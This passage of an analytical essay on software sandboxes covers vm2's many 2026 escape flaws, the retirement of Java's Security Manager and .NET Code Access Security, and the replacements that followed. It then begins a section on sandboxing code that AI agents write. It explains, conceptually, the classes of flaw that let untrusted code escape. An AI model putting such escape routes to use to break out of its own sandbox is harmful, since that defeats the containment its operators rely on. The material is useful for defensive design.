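Simek resumed work on vm2 in late October 2025 with version 3.10, titled "Resurrection". *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*, an article on the German technology news site heise, found no stated reason for the return. Simek had abandoned vm2 because Node.js had become too complex to keep up with, and Node.js had not become simpler since.

In January 2026 vm2 disclosed a flaw, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, in how it handled promises, which are JavaScript objects that represent a result still to come. The sandbox contained two kinds of promise, and vm2 filtered the values passed to untrusted code from only one kind. Ordinary asynchronous functions return the other kind. A short fix added the missing filter.

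A much larger batch of flaws followed around May. Press totals vary with the date and with which flaws the writer included, so databases that copy the project's advisories are better for counting. releasealert.dev's *CVE History* lists 41 entries for vm2 up to late July 2026, including 29 from 2026. Of the 29, one is the January flaw, and the project fixed the other 28 in versions 3.10.5 to 3.11.4. Eighteen of those 28 are rated critical. heise's *Node.js* reported that version 3.11.4 alone fixed four flaws with the maximum severity score of 10.

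Patchstack's *Npm vm2 Npm <= 3.11.5 is vulnerable* (2026) records another flaw, with a score of 9.8, on 17 August. OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass* (2026) records a critical one on 27 September. By early December, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* had 45 entries for the year, about 30 of them published after the May batch. That list omits some flaws in the releasealert.dev list. Merging the two and removing duplicates gives about 60 for 2026.

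Some of these flaws only crash the host or reveal file paths, and many of the later ones work only if a developer has given the sandbox access to a particular module. Still, the same few mistakes recur across them.

These sandboxes failed partly because their denylists were incomplete. vm2 blocks a list of dangerous Node.js modules, but OSV's *CVE-2026-47140* describes two that the list missed, which let untrusted code run commands in the host process. A later advisory reports that the list had also omitted the module for starting other programs. In other cases, a developer had blocked a module, but untrusted code could get the same functions from a related module or by using another form of the blocked module's name. Java's denylist of packages had the same weakness.

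Another cause was ambient authority. When a developer allows the sandbox to use a module, vm2 wraps the module in a proxy so that untrusted code cannot alter it, but the module's functions still run with all the powers of the host process. GitLab's list includes cryptography and database modules that could load compiled code into the host, and a networking module that could expose the host's credentials. In these cases the proxy worked as designed, but it controlled only changes to the module and did not limit what the module could do.

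Fixes often left a variant of the attack open, as they had in Java. At least nine of GitLab's 45 entries describe a way around an earlier fix or protection. One example involves nesting, a setting that lets sandboxed code create its own sandboxes. Sinha (2026), in *vm2*, reported that untrusted code could give the inner sandbox any permissions it liked, even if the developer had forbidden the outer one to load any modules. Version 3.11.1 rejected that combination of settings, but it missed cases where the developer left out the module setting, which has the same effect. Version 3.11.4 covered those cases, and a later advisory describes a third form of the same configuration. The maintainer now calls nesting an escape hatch by design and warns against using it with untrusted code.

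vm2 even had its own version of Java's shortcuts. It normally analyses untrusted code before running it, but to save time it skipped this step if the code didn't contain certain words. Untrusted code could then reach the library's internal security functions. Time limits were a problem as well, as they had been for Stinner. vm2's timer can't interrupt a single long operation in the runtime's compiled code, and it stops when the main call returns, although the engine may run more of the untrusted code afterwards.

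### Paths that did not exist when the sandbox was written

New-style classes had opened holes in rexec without anyone changing rexec. vm2's maintainers faced the same problem more often, because JavaScript and Node.js keep gaining features. Several of the 2026 flaws depended on fairly recent additions, including two that involved WebAssembly, a compact code format that JavaScript engines can run alongside JavaScript.

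| Addition | What vm2 had not covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A property linking an error to its cause, in the 2022 edition of JavaScript | Host objects reachable through that property | Escape |
| A function for listing the calls in progress, in Node.js 22.9 | The host's own calls in that list | Disclosure of file paths and function names |
| WebAssembly features in Node.js 25 | A route to a host object | Escape |
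| Integration of WebAssembly with promises | Error objects from the host that reached untrusted code through a promise | Escape |
| Changes to the JavaScript engine in Node.js 26 | An internal optimisation that still treated promise methods as unmodified after vm2 had replaced them | Escape |

GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) lists the first WebAssembly flaw as affecting only Node.js 25. An application could become vulnerable when its developer upgraded Node.js, even if vm2 and the application's own code stayed the same. Staying on the old version would have avoided this flaw but eventually left the application without security fixes for Node.js itself.

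OSV's *CVE-2026-47210* describes a flaw in WebAssembly's integration with promises. vm2's maintainers responded by removing two WebAssembly functions from the sandbox. GitLab then listed another escape, on Node.js 26, that used a different WebAssembly function to break the same protection.

The error-cause flaw was a more ordinary mistake. vm2 already removed host objects from two other kinds of error that contain further errors. According to the project's documentation, it handled causes too, but the code did not do this. A module allowlist would not have helped, because the escape used errors, which any JavaScript program can produce and catch.

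A sandbox of this kind therefore needs continual work to stay as secure as it was. For each release of the language, the engine and the runtime, someone has to work out whether a new feature creates a path between the two sides. The people who add the features mostly write them for programs that have no sandbox, so they have little reason to check. When users asked in 2023 why so many flaws were appearing after years of work, XmiliaH answered that nobody on the project had looked into those parts of Node.js before. XmiliaH would have loved to study all of Node.js and its engine in detail, but didn't have the time.

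### Is a sandbox that is still being patched worth using?

vm2's defenders can reply that every program has flaws and that the revived project fixes them. There is something in this. Anyone who still runs vm2 is much safer with a current version than with one from 2023, whose known escapes include some with public exploits. A long list of advisories may partly reflect closer scrutiny, and each repair removes a flaw that an attacker might have found first. When heise reported on the May releases, the developers had given no warning of attackers exploiting the flaws.

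The rate of discovery had not fallen. About 30 advisories, including some for full escapes, came after a batch that had already closed 28 flaws. A patch also protects users only after somebody has reported the flaw and the users have installed the new version. One flaw fixed in version 3.11.0 had been present since version 3.9.6, which predates the discontinuation, so even users who always updated promptly were exposed to it until the fix.

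Patching also depends on a few people continuing to do it. Vonblankenburg described vm2 in 2023 as a passion project with essentially two maintainers. After they stopped, the project released no fixes for more than two years. Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2*, written after the January flaw, accepted that the maintainers intended to keep fixing bypasses but compared the work to whack-a-mole and recommended isolation instead.

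The vm2 maintainers say in their documentation that new bypasses are likely and that vm2 should not be a user's only line of defence. They consider it suitable for uses such as running plugins from vetted authors, when the application needs fast communication with the plugin and has other layers of security. For code from completely untrusted sources, they strongly recommend better isolation, such as a separate process, a container or a virtual machine.

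That advice seems right. If the accounting firm knows the company that wrote its chart plugin, vm2 could stop a careless plugin from damaging the host's data, and regular patches make it better at this. If strangers can upload plugins, one of them may already know of an unpatched escape, and the firm would need a barrier outside the process to contain the plugin.

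## Why did Java and .NET abandon their in-process sandboxes?

Java's developers marked the Security Manager for removal in 2021 and permanently disabled it in 2025. JEP 411, the 2021 proposal, mainly argues that the Security Manager took a lot of work to maintain and hardly anybody used it. It says little about the published escapes. Microsoft, which dropped a similar sandbox from its .NET platform, put more weight on escapes.

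### A burden on the whole library

*JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024), the proposal to disable the Security Manager, describes how much work the Security Manager caused. Over 1,000 methods in Java's library had to check permissions when it was on, and over 1,200 had to raise their own privileges. For example, the method that returns the local time had to raise its privileges because it reads a time-zone file belonging to the Java runtime, and the program asking for the time might not be allowed to read files.

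Mistakes in these methods could cause the missing checks and confused deputies that attackers exploited. Such mistakes could also break harmless programs, because a request failed if the library's developers forgot to raise its privileges.

The maintainers of Java's core libraries therefore reviewed every change to these methods and audited every new feature with the Security Manager in mind. The checks had spread from files and networking to databases, XML and windowing. About 4,000 tests had accumulated since Java 1.0. Mullan and Buckley expected to delete over 50,000 lines of code, including the tests.

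Mullan also notes that some permissions allowed a series of operations that were each safe but together dangerous enough to need a more powerful permission. Reviewers who looked at one method at a time could easily miss this.

All this work supported a feature that was off by default. Anyone who added a networking method to the library had to design it for the Security Manager, even though very few programs that called the method would turn the Security Manager on.

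### Why so few applications enabled it

Suppose the accounting firm only wants to stop its program from reading files outside one folder. The firm could not set that rule alone, because the Security Manager, once on, blocked every sensitive operation that the policy did not allow. The firm would also have had to grant permission to write files, connect to the network and do whatever else the program did. Mullan points out that Java had no negative permissions, which could have allowed everything except reading files.

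This was the kind of allowlist that Saltzer and Schroeder preferred, and forgotten entries caused visible failures, as they had predicted. But a developer whose program had stopped working could grant AllPermission, which allows everything, and this was easier than finding the missing entry.

Stack inspection made the problem worse because it checked every caller. If the firm's program used a library that kept a log file, both the library and the program needed permission to write the log, even if the program never touched it directly. The library's author could avoid this by using doPrivileged, but Mullan thought the rules for using it safely were far more complicated than most developers cared to learn. Developers therefore often granted permissions their own code didn't need, even though stack inspection was meant to enforce least privilege.

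Mullan also blames performance, saying the access-control algorithm often slowed programs unacceptably, but gives no measurements. Holzinger and colleagues' benchmarks don't settle the question, because they measured only how removing shortcuts affected performance.

In 25 years, only a handful of applications shipped with a policy restricting their own operations. Mullan's example is Elasticsearch, a search engine. The web server Tomcat also supplied policy files, but developers building applications on it still had to work out which permissions their code and libraries needed.

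Even enabling the Security Manager often achieved little. Mullan and Buckley say most of the few applications that enabled it granted all permissions to their code, although they base this on experience, not a survey. *Self-Protecting Sandbox using SecurityManager* (2015), a programmer's post on the Terse Systems blog, likewise reports that server applications mostly ran with the Security Manager off or with AllPermission.

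Coker, Maass and colleagues (2015) suspected that Java's security model was more flexible than developers needed, and that the extra complexity weakened security without making the sandbox more useful. In *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox*, they compared how harmless open-source applications used the Security Manager with how exploits behaved. They found that developers regularly misunderstood or misused the security mechanisms, and that the harmless applications left much of the flexibility unused.

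Exploits often disabled the Security Manager while the program was running. In *Further Defenses for the Security Manager*, an OpenJDK mailing-list discussion with Java's developers, the research team distinguished "self-protecting" managers from "defenseless" ones. A manager is defenseless if its policy gives the restricted code permissions that let it escape, for example by replacing the manager, and self-protecting if it does not.

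The team proposed two rules for programs with a self-protecting manager. Nobody could replace or disable the manager, and code could not directly load other code with more permissions than itself. Enforcing these rules stopped a representative share of Java 7 exploits without breaking the harmless applications.

A simpler Security Manager might therefore have been considerably safer. But the rules would not have made policies easier to write. They also would not have helped an application that granted every permission, because doing so would have left its manager unprotected. By 2021 Mullan considered it impractical to fix the Security Manager's many drawbacks.

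### Applets disappeared and other threats grew

The Security Manager was originally designed to contain applets, and applets were disappearing. In 2017, Java's developers deprecated the Applet API (the set of classes for writing applets), meaning they advised programmers to stop using it. Oracle dropped the browser plugin that ran applets from its version of Java in 2018. According to Oracle's *JDK 26 Release Notes*, the Applet API was removed in JDK 26, the 2026 release of the Java Development Kit, by which time current browsers no longer supported applets.

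Mullan argues that the Security Manager also did little about the threats that remained. It could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software issues on a 2020 industry list. One of these issues involves XML, a text format for structured data. An XML document can refer to an outside file or web address, and a program reading the document may fetch whatever it refers to. Another is improper input validation, which means accepting data without checking it adequately.

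Mullan and Buckley argue more generally that most current threats involve malicious data, which the Security Manager was poorly equipped to stop. It granted code permissions based on where the code came from. When a trusted program reads a malicious document, all the code on the stack may be trusted, in which case the checks pass.

Java's developers had to build defences against malicious data into the parts of the library that handled it. They added filters that can reject serialized objects before the runtime rebuilds them, and settings that stop XML processing from connecting to outside machines. Mullan and Buckley wanted to spend more time on defences like these, and expected removing the Security Manager to free up some of that time.

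The figure of 19 out of 25 somewhat understates what a sandbox can do, because a sandbox may limit the damage from a flaw it cannot prevent. If the accounting program's policy allowed connections only to the firm's own server, a malicious XML document could not make the program contact any other server. Mullan acknowledges that limiting damage was one aim of the Java 1.2 redesign. But this protection needed a carefully restricted policy, and very few applications had one.

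### From deprecation to disablement

Java's developers withdrew the Security Manager gradually so that existing programs had time to adapt.

| Release | Year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Java 12 | 2019 | Users can forbid a program to install a Security Manager while running |
| Java 17 | 2021 | Java's developers deprecate the Security Manager for removal, and the runtime warns anyone who enables it |
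| Java 18 | 2022 | The runtime forbids such installation unless the user explicitly allows it |
| JDK 24 | 2025 | Nobody can enable the Security Manager |
| JDK 25 | 2025 | Java's developers deprecate several related permission classes for removal |

In JDK 24, an application that tries to enable the Security Manager at startup stops with an error, so its operator won't wrongly believe the sandbox is on. Most libraries that supported the Security Manager still work, because the runtime returns null when they look for one, and doPrivileged just runs the code it is given.

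A few libraries had used parts of the Security Manager's API to enforce their own permission rules. In JDK 24, the methods they called to check permissions always deny permission. Mullan and Buckley considered making these methods always succeed, which would have been more convenient, but an application could then have lost its protections without anyone noticing.

Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, in the JDK 24 documentation, says a future release will remove the API. OpenJDK's *Deprecate security permission classes for removal* explains that the classes deprecated in JDK 25 had no further use once the Security Manager was disabled.

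The Security Manager API itself probably still exists. JDK 27 came out on 15 September 2026 (Mullan, 2026, *JDK 27 Security Enhancements*). InfoQ (2026) lists its nine main features and six that Java's developers had planned by August for JDK 28, which is due in March 2027. None of these fifteen features removes the API. This isn't conclusive, because Java's developers can remove deprecated methods without listing the change as a main feature.

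### What the remaining users lost

Neither proposal aimed to replace the Security Manager, so its remaining users had some reasonable objections. Some of these users had never used it as a sandbox. NetBeans, a program for writing software, used a custom Security Manager to stop plugins from calling the method that shuts down the Java process. It only needed a way to intercept the call and didn't need a policy file.

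Mullan considered keeping the API for such uses but rejected the idea because developers would still have had to learn a complicated security architecture to do a simple job, and the hooks would have stayed throughout the library. Instead, JEP 411 promised alternatives for the uses that Java's maintainers considered important, including blocking the shutdown method.

Three years later, Mullan and Buckley reported that they had designed and tested several general mechanisms for intercepting calls but would not adopt any. The uses were too varied, and the core libraries group was unwilling to maintain an open-ended set of interception points forever. JEP 486 instead includes an example Java agent, a program that can change an application's code as the runtime loads it. This one replaces each call to the shutdown method with an error.

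This can stop a careless plugin from closing NetBeans, but it is only a safety aid. Mullan and Buckley warn that malicious code had innumerable ways around the Security Manager's interception of calls. Developers who had waited for the promised replacement got a technique they would have to adapt and maintain themselves.

Other projects had trouble with the timing. *KIP-1006* is a plan for removing Security Manager support from Apache Kafka, which passes streams of data between computer systems, and it includes no argument for keeping that support. Kafka 4.0 had to run on Java 11, where the Security Manager was not yet deprecated, and on Java 17, which lacked the replacement for a related API that programs use to handle a user's identity. Kafka's developers would therefore have had to support both the old and new APIs.

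For applications that did use the Security Manager as a sandbox, Mullan and Buckley recommend containers, virtual machines and operating-system restrictions. These are easier to learn and far more widely used, but they don't isolate a plugin from the program it runs in. A container around the accounting program can protect the rest of the machine from the program and its chart plugin, but it doesn't protect the program's customer records from the plugin, because both are inside the container. To protect the records, the firm would have to move the plugin into a separate process or find another way to divide the program. Elasticsearch's developers faced this problem and built their own replacement for the Security Manager.

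The deprecation of Java's Security Manager seems to have met little public resistance. Inside Java (2024), a news site run by Oracle's Java team, mentions almost no community feedback afterward. Mullan and Buckley saw hardly any discussion of the warnings in Java 17 and later versions. Tomcat and several programming tools dropped support for the Security Manager, and the maintainers of Jakarta EE, a set of standards for business applications, stopped requiring it.

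The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody objected, because only people who enabled the Security Manager on a recent version saw the warnings. Cautious organisations often stay on old versions for years, and every release before JDK 24 still includes the Security Manager. The decision by Tomcat's maintainers is better evidence, because they had supported the Security Manager and knew what their users would lose.

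### Code Access Security in .NET

In 2002, Microsoft released the .NET Framework, a platform for running programs written in languages such as C#. It included Code Access Security, which worked much like Java's sandbox. When the runtime loaded code, it used a policy to assign permissions based on evidence such as the website the code came from and who had signed it.

When a .NET program tried to open a file, the library required the relevant permission and the runtime checked whether the callers on the stack had it. Trusted code could assert a permission to stop the check from reaching its own callers, much as doPrivileged did in Java. Programmers who used either carelessly could create confused deputies.

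Microsoft withdrew Code Access Security in stages. In .NET Framework 4, released in 2010, the runtime stopped applying the machine-wide policy by default, although a host program could still load code with restricted permissions. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it does not support Code Access Security as a security boundary for partially trusted code, especially code of unknown origin. It advises developers not to run such code without other security measures.

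Microsoft left Code Access Security out of .NET Core, which it first released in 2016 as the successor to the .NET Framework. It kept some of the old classes so that existing code could still compile, but they enforced nothing, and Microsoft marked most of them obsolete in .NET 5 in 2020. In 2021, Mullan cited .NET as evidence that the software industry was moving away from decisions based on permissions.

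According to Microsoft's guide to .NET Framework technologies missing from newer versions, Microsoft stopped treating Code Access Security as a security boundary because the framework and runtime contained too many cases in which code could gain extra privileges. Code Access Security also made .NET more complicated and could affect the correctness and speed of applications that never meant to use it. Microsoft recommends using operating system boundaries instead, such as virtual machines, containers and separate user accounts.

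### How far bypasses, cost and disuse explain the decisions

The two platforms had similar sandboxes and recommended similar replacements, but their developers gave different reasons for dropping them.

| Possible cause | Java | .NET |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses | Not a main reason, although Mullan mentions the large number of checks to keep secure | A main reason |
| Cost to the platform | A main reason | A further reason |
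| Disuse | A main reason | Mentioned only through the effects on applications that did not use the sandbox |
| End of applets | A contributing reason | Not mentioned |

By 2021, Java's developers had less need to discuss bypasses. The exploits that Holzinger and colleagues studied had mattered mainly because a web page could run an applet on a visitor's computer, and Oracle had removed the browser plugin in 2018. If browsers had still run applets, the developers could not have disabled the Security Manager so easily, whatever its flaws, because it was the main restraint on applets.

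Bypasses also created much of the maintenance work. Some of the 4,000 tests checked that old exploits no longer worked, and reviewers examined changes to sensitive methods because a mistake could open a new hole. Java's developers worked continually toward complete mediation, but the exploits show that they still did not achieve it.

Mullan considered leaving the Security Manager in place without improving it, but even that would have required continued maintenance, which Java's developers were no longer willing to do for so few users. They might have changed their minds if more people had used it, although vm2 was discontinued in 2023 despite being popular.

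## What replaced these sandboxes, and can isolation inside one process work?

The alternatives that Mullan and Buckley recommended for Java, such as containers, virtual machines and seccomp, all work from outside the process. A process can open files and connections only through the operating system, which can block a request whichever route the code took through the language runtime, so nobody has to find all those routes first.

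This advice doesn't suit every program. A plugin may need constant, fast access to its host's data, and some operators will never configure a container. Several projects have therefore kept building restrictions into the process itself.

### A second process with one narrow channel

The sandbox in PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, uses two processes. A trusted controller starts a second process, which runs the untrusted code in a special build of PyPy. In that build, a stub replaces every call to an outside function. The stub writes the function's name and arguments to a pipe (a channel between two processes) and waits for the controller's answer.

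If the chart plugin ran this way, it would read its figures as follows:

1. The plugin asks to open a file, and the stub passes the request to the controller.
2. The controller looks up the path in a directory tree of its own making, which might contain nothing but the figures.
3. If the file is there, the controller replies with a number that stands for it. The controller makes this number up, so the plugin never holds a real operating-system file handle.
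4. The plugin asks to read from that number. The controller matches the number to the file, reads the contents and sends them back.

The plugin could examine every object in its own process, as attackers did in pysandbox, and still not find a function that opens a file directly. The controller can also limit how much memory and time the plugin uses.

An attacker might still exploit a memory error in the compiled PyPy program. PyPy's developers think this is unlikely, because a code generator writes PyPy's C code and they only have to trust the generator, which is much smaller. The sandboxed build also contains extra checks against such errors. But the design uses no operating-system restrictions, so an attacker who took over the second process would have its ordinary permissions. Adding seccomp would limit the system calls that attacker could make.

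Upkeep was a bigger problem. PyPy's developers now describe this version as old and unmaintained. They tested it with the Python 2 version of PyPy, and most built-in modules are disabled. The description they link to for its successor dates from 2019. The controller had far fewer routes to guard than pysandbox, but somebody still had to keep it working as Python changed.

### Checks patched into the running Java platform

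Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, replaced the Security Manager with "entitlements", which are named permissions for actions such as making outbound network connections. Elasticsearch developer David Turner explained in the Elastic forum thread *EntitlementBootstrap failure preventing startup* that Elasticsearch connects to its own Java process at startup and loads an agent, which patches the running Java platform to add checks to security-sensitive methods. These checks in effect replace the ones Java's developers removed, and Elastic now has to maintain them itself.

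A policy lists the entitlements of each component's modules (Java's units of packaged code). When a check fails, the error names the component, the module, the missing entitlement and a single class. This suggests that the decision depends only on the code that made the call, whereas the Security Manager checked every caller on the stack. Policies would then be easier to write, because a program wouldn't need permission for everything its libraries do. But code without a powerful entitlement could more easily misuse a library that has one, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

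Turner described the aim as low-level protection against remote code execution, in which an attacker gets a server to run code the attacker has chosen. Elastic also limits what plugins may request. Its documentation page *Entitlements* describes the permissions available to them, including one for managing threads. Elastic thinks plugins rarely need that permission, although many third-party libraries do.

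Outside plugins cannot be granted some other powers, such as creating a class loader. A user named eereiter, whose custom search plugin failed because it created one, was told on the forum that outside code able to load arbitrary classes could compromise the server, that nobody can turn entitlements off, and that the plugin would have to be reworked. The restriction was inconvenient but reasonable, since about half of the Java exploits that Holzinger and colleagues studied involved improper class loading.

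Entitlements also broke parts of Elasticsearch. In *LDAP Connection Elastic*, a user posted an error from 18 April 2025 showing that Elasticsearch could not reach their Active Directory server, which holds a company's user accounts. Elasticsearch looks up those accounts over LDAP, a standard protocol, but its LDAP library had no entitlement to make network connections. Elastic acknowledged that its policy was too restrictive and blocked Active Directory logins by default. It lists the problem under version 9.0.0, but the policy in its workaround also names 8.18.0, and Elastic fixed the missing entitlement in 8.18.2. Turner said that version 8.18 still relied on the Security Manager, which is hard to reconcile with the workaround and fix for that version.

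Elastic's list of known issues includes two more failures of this kind:

- On Windows, where capital letters in a path make no difference, entitlements treated them as significant. Elasticsearch could refuse to start if someone typed its folder name in lower case.
- In versions 9.2.8 and 9.3.3, Elastic changed the type of error that a failed check raises. Google's login library had relied on the old type as a signal to look for credentials elsewhere, so some users lost access to their Google Cloud storage.

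These failures affected availability and were not escapes, so they were the kind of mistake Saltzer and Schroeder preferred. Elastic's notes for 8.18.2 also include a change that makes entitlements check hidden frames, calls that the runtime normally omits when it lists the stack. The first version may therefore not always have identified the caller correctly.

OpenSearch, a search engine that began as a copy of Elasticsearch's code, used the Security Manager to keep plugins away from files, network connections and other resources. The Security Manager also protected OpenSearch from flaws in the packages it depended on. OpenSearch replaced the Security Manager in version 3.0. *Finding Alternatives to Security Manager* (Kumar and Perkins, 2025) lists the options OpenSearch's developers explored, including systemd (a Linux service manager that can restrict programs), a different Java runtime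 and a Java agent.

OpenSearch's developers chose the agent. It uses ByteBuddy, a library for rewriting Java code, to insert instructions into Java's own methods, as Apache Solr's developers explain in a proposal to adapt it for their own search engine. When a program calls one of these methods, the inserted code can examine the stack to identify the caller, consult a policy and refuse the call. This covers plugins without changing them. Upgrading caused some trouble. In *OpenSearch 3.0.0 fails to start*, a user who had kept the runtime settings from version 2.19.2 got an error naming one of the agent's classes.

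A Java agent can check only the methods its developers thought to patch. In *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*, Mathieu (2024) told Java's developers that it was tolerable for a plugin to shut down the process, because ordinary monitoring would reveal it. File access worried Mathieu much more, because Java has several sets of methods for it and missing one could expose configuration files. The search engines' developers are therefore now responsible for making sure every sensitive operation is checked. Java's own maintainers previously had that job, and they missed checks even though they knew the library far better.

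*Elasticsearch Securing a search engine while maintaining usability*, an older talk by Reelsen, describes a second defence in case the Security Manager failed. At startup, Elasticsearch told the operating system to refuse any later attempt it made to start another program. Neither Elasticsearch nor an attacker who had taken it over could reverse this request.

### Solr's argument over upkeep

Solr's developers had adopted the Security Manager to reduce the effect of attacks, especially remote code execution, according to Apache Solr's *SOLR-13984*. In spring 2026, Jan Høydahl (2026) asked them to approve the OpenSearch-style agent. The agent would restrict file access and network connections, and control which code could shut down the Java process or start other programs.

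David Smiley asked why Solr should maintain a security mechanism when operators could use an existing one. Smiley saw the Security Manager as an extra layer, not a front-line defence, and thought a failure in such a layer should not count as a vulnerability. Jason Gerlowski liked the agent's design because it didn't depend on developers remembering to call a path-checking method wherever Solr read a file. But Solr's developers were search specialists, and Gerlowski thought users would be safer with operating-system tools supported by communities of security experts. OpenSearch had more corporate backing and could more easily keep up the maintenance.

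Høydahl answered that the Security Manager's file controls had saved Solr from many published vulnerabilities, and that one central check was more sustainable than separate checks in over 100 places. Høydahl also doubted that many small and medium organisations set up operating-system restrictions.

That doubt is fair, but it also counts against the proposal. The agent's first release would only log violations by default, so operators would have to turn on blocking. An organisation that never configures systemd may well never turn on blocking either. Solr's developers did plan to make blocking the default in a later release.

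By June the two sides had moved closer to agreement. Gerlowski called the agent a clear improvement and suggested reviewing it after a year or two. Høydahl proposed releasing it as an added layer and dropping it if it proved too hard to maintain. The core could perhaps move into a project shared with OpenSearch. Høydahl had already written the code, which added more than 5,400 lines across 62 files.

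Høydahl was most concerned about bugs in Solr that let an outsider choose which file the server reads or which machine it contacts. Such an outsider controls a file name or an address, not code inside the process, and so has no direct way to tamper with the agent. The proposal also covers plugins, but malicious ones are harder to guard against because Mullan and Buckley's warning about the many ways around intercepted calls applies to them.

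### A seat belt for Node.js

Node.js, the platform that vm2 runs on, has had its own permission model since version 20. When an operator turns it on, Node.js blocks access to files, the network, other programs and several other resources unless the operator has allowed it. The permissions apply to the whole process, so if the accounting program can read the customer records, its chart plugin can too. The permission model therefore can't do the job Simek wrote vm2 for.

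*Permissions*, a page of the official Node.js documentation, describes the permission model as a "seat belt" that keeps trusted code from accidentally changing files or using resources, and says that malicious code can bypass it. It lists known gaps, including that the model does not cover files that are already open or stop a process from interfering with certain other programs that the same user is running. For the second gap, it recommends operating-system isolation.

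All the same, the project publishes a security advisory when somebody finds a new gap, and it published at least ten in the first seven months of 2026. In several cases the developers had checked one way of doing something and missed another:

- **Local sockets**, which programs on one machine use to communicate. In January, according to Node.js' *Tuesday, January 13, 2026 Security Releases* (2026), the developers fixed a flaw that let code connect to these sockets without network permission. Node.js' *Tuesday, March 24, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) lists a related flaw, which let code create a socket and accept connections.
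- **File operations.** The March release added a read check that one function lacked, although all the comparable functions had it. It also completed an earlier fix that had protected one form of an operation but not its equivalent.
- **Diagnostic reports.** Node.js' *June 2026 Security Releases* (2026) includes a flaw in how Node.js checked where code could write these reports. A month later, Node.js' *Wednesday, July 29, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) listed another that let code write them outside the permitted folders.

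The most serious flaws concerned file paths. One in January and one in July could let code access files outside the folders the operator had allowed, and the developers rated both high-severity.

The number of advisories partly reflects how hard people were looking for flaws. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports Node.js, saw the March flaws as a sign of both closer scrutiny and a feature still maturing. The foundation later wrote that vulnerability reports to the project rose 4.6-fold in February, after tools that use AI agents to scan code arrived (OpenJS Foundation, 2026). The model's developers were still finding unchecked routes more than a year after they stopped calling it experimental, though the advisories don't show that it is getting worse.

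The advisories and documentation are not entirely consistent about what the permission model is for. Some of the July advisories refer to an "intended security boundary", which the documentation disclaims. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-58043* suggests leaving the permission model off to avoid the July path flaw. This removes the faulty check but also every other restriction, so an attacker inside the process would have more access than before. Red Hat acknowledges that users may lose a layer of security.

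According to the foundation, teams most often avoided the permission model because they didn't know which permissions their applications needed. Java's policy files had caused the same problem. In 2026 the Node.js developers added an audit mode, which records what the model would block but doesn't block it. They also let a program give up permissions while it runs. The accounting program could read its settings at startup and then permanently give up access to the folder that holds them, although any files it had already opened would stay open.

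### Designs that start with no authority

Entitlements, agents and the Node.js permission model all restrict code that would otherwise have the powers of the process. Some other designs start with code that can only compute, and the host deliberately grants it each additional power.

JavaScript suits this approach because the language has no way of its own to open a file or use a network. The browser or Node.js supplies these abilities as objects, which a host can withhold. Hardened JavaScript, which the software company Agoric helped to develop, also freezes the shared built-in objects so that one piece of code cannot use them to tamper with another. Agoric's *GHSA-7cg8-pq9v-x98q*, a security advisory for one of its libraries, describes the goal as a sandbox that can reach only what its caller chooses to expose. Pysandbox used an empty namespace for a similar purpose, but Python's reflection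 exposes much more than JavaScript's, where a function can keep private variables that other code has no ordinary way to inspect.

The early libraries still had security-critical bugs. In *Realms-shim Security Updates*, Warner (2019) reported four in Agoric's Realms shim and SES libraries. The first, which a user reported on 14 September 2019, allowed an escape from the sandbox. Two more bugs in the Realms shim followed in early October. Agoric fixed them and then retired the library. Warner (2019) explained in *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security* that its replacement was simpler and had a smaller attack surface. This change moved Agoric closer to Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify the whole check, whereas vm2's maintainers kept patching a complicated mechanism.

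Figma, a design tool that runs in the browser, used the Realms shim to confine plugins. After the shim's flaws became known, Figma switched to a small JavaScript engine compiled to WebAssembly. WebAssembly forms the sandbox in this design, although in vm2 it was one more feature that untrusted code could use to escape.

A WebAssembly runtime gives a module a block of memory and keeps all of the module's memory accesses inside it. The module can call only the outside functions that the host supplies when loading it. If the host supplies none, the module can calculate but cannot open a file or a network connection. For the chart plugin, the accounting program might supply one function that returns the figures and another that draws a line. The developer can read this whole allowlist in a few seconds, and adding a feature to the host does not extend it.

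Figma's change also dealt with leaked host objects, which had caused most of vm2's problems. With the Realms shim, the plugin and the host ran in the same JavaScript engine. After the change, the plugin's objects existed only in the second engine's memory. The two sides exchanged numbers and copied data, so the plugin never held a host object. However, execution was slower, and data had to be converted when it passed between the two sides.

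Figma also divides a plugin's access between two parts. According to *Figma Plugin*, a thesis chapter, the main code can access the design document but runs in the sandbox. An optional user interface runs in a separate frame with access to the browser's own functions, and the two parts exchange messages.

These designs still depend on a good deal of trusted code. A mistake in the WebAssembly runtime, such as a missing memory check, could expose the host's memory. The functions the host supplies run with the host's authority, so a plugin could misuse that authority through a carelessly written one (the confused deputy problem). A plugin can also loop forever unless the host sets a time limit. But this trusted code is much easier to review than the whole Python runtime or Java's class library.

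### Which designs have lasted, and against whom?

Isolation inside one process can work, but how well depends on what the attacker controls. Elasticsearch's entitlements, OpenSearch's agent and the Node.js permission model are all in use today and are most convincing against accidents and against outsiders who can send data but cannot run code. Someone who tricks a search engine into opening the wrong file meets a check they cannot alter. They may also stop a careless plugin, or slow an attacker who has only just got code running. They are a poor choice as the only barrier against code written to escape, because such code can look for a method that nobody patched.

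The stronger in-process design for untrusted code gives the code its own memory and a short list of functions it can call. Figma has kept a similar sandbox for plugins by outside developers. That is encouraging, but one company's experience can't show how the design would hold up if attackers targeted it as heavily as they did Java. Browsers, which run JavaScript and WebAssembly from any website, have been targeted that heavily for decades. Their makers also use the operating system to restrict the processes that display web pages, in case the engine fails to contain the code.

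## Have sandboxes for model-written code failed in the same way?

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses actions, such as searching the web or querying a database, and the program carries them out. In some agents, the model acts by writing short programs, so the agent runs code that nobody has reviewed, often close to the user's data and credentials. Developers have tried to confine this code with sandboxes much like the ones that failed in Python and JavaScript, and researchers have found similar flaws in them.

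### Why agents run code, and why developers chose Pyodide

Suppose the accounting firm adds an AI assistant to its program, and a bookkeeper asks which customers pay latest. In one common arrangement, the model calls one tool (a function the developer has made available to it) at a time, so it might fetch each customer's invoices in turn and then do the arithmetic itself. A model that writes Python can instead fetch all the invoices in a loop, average the delays and sort the results in one step.

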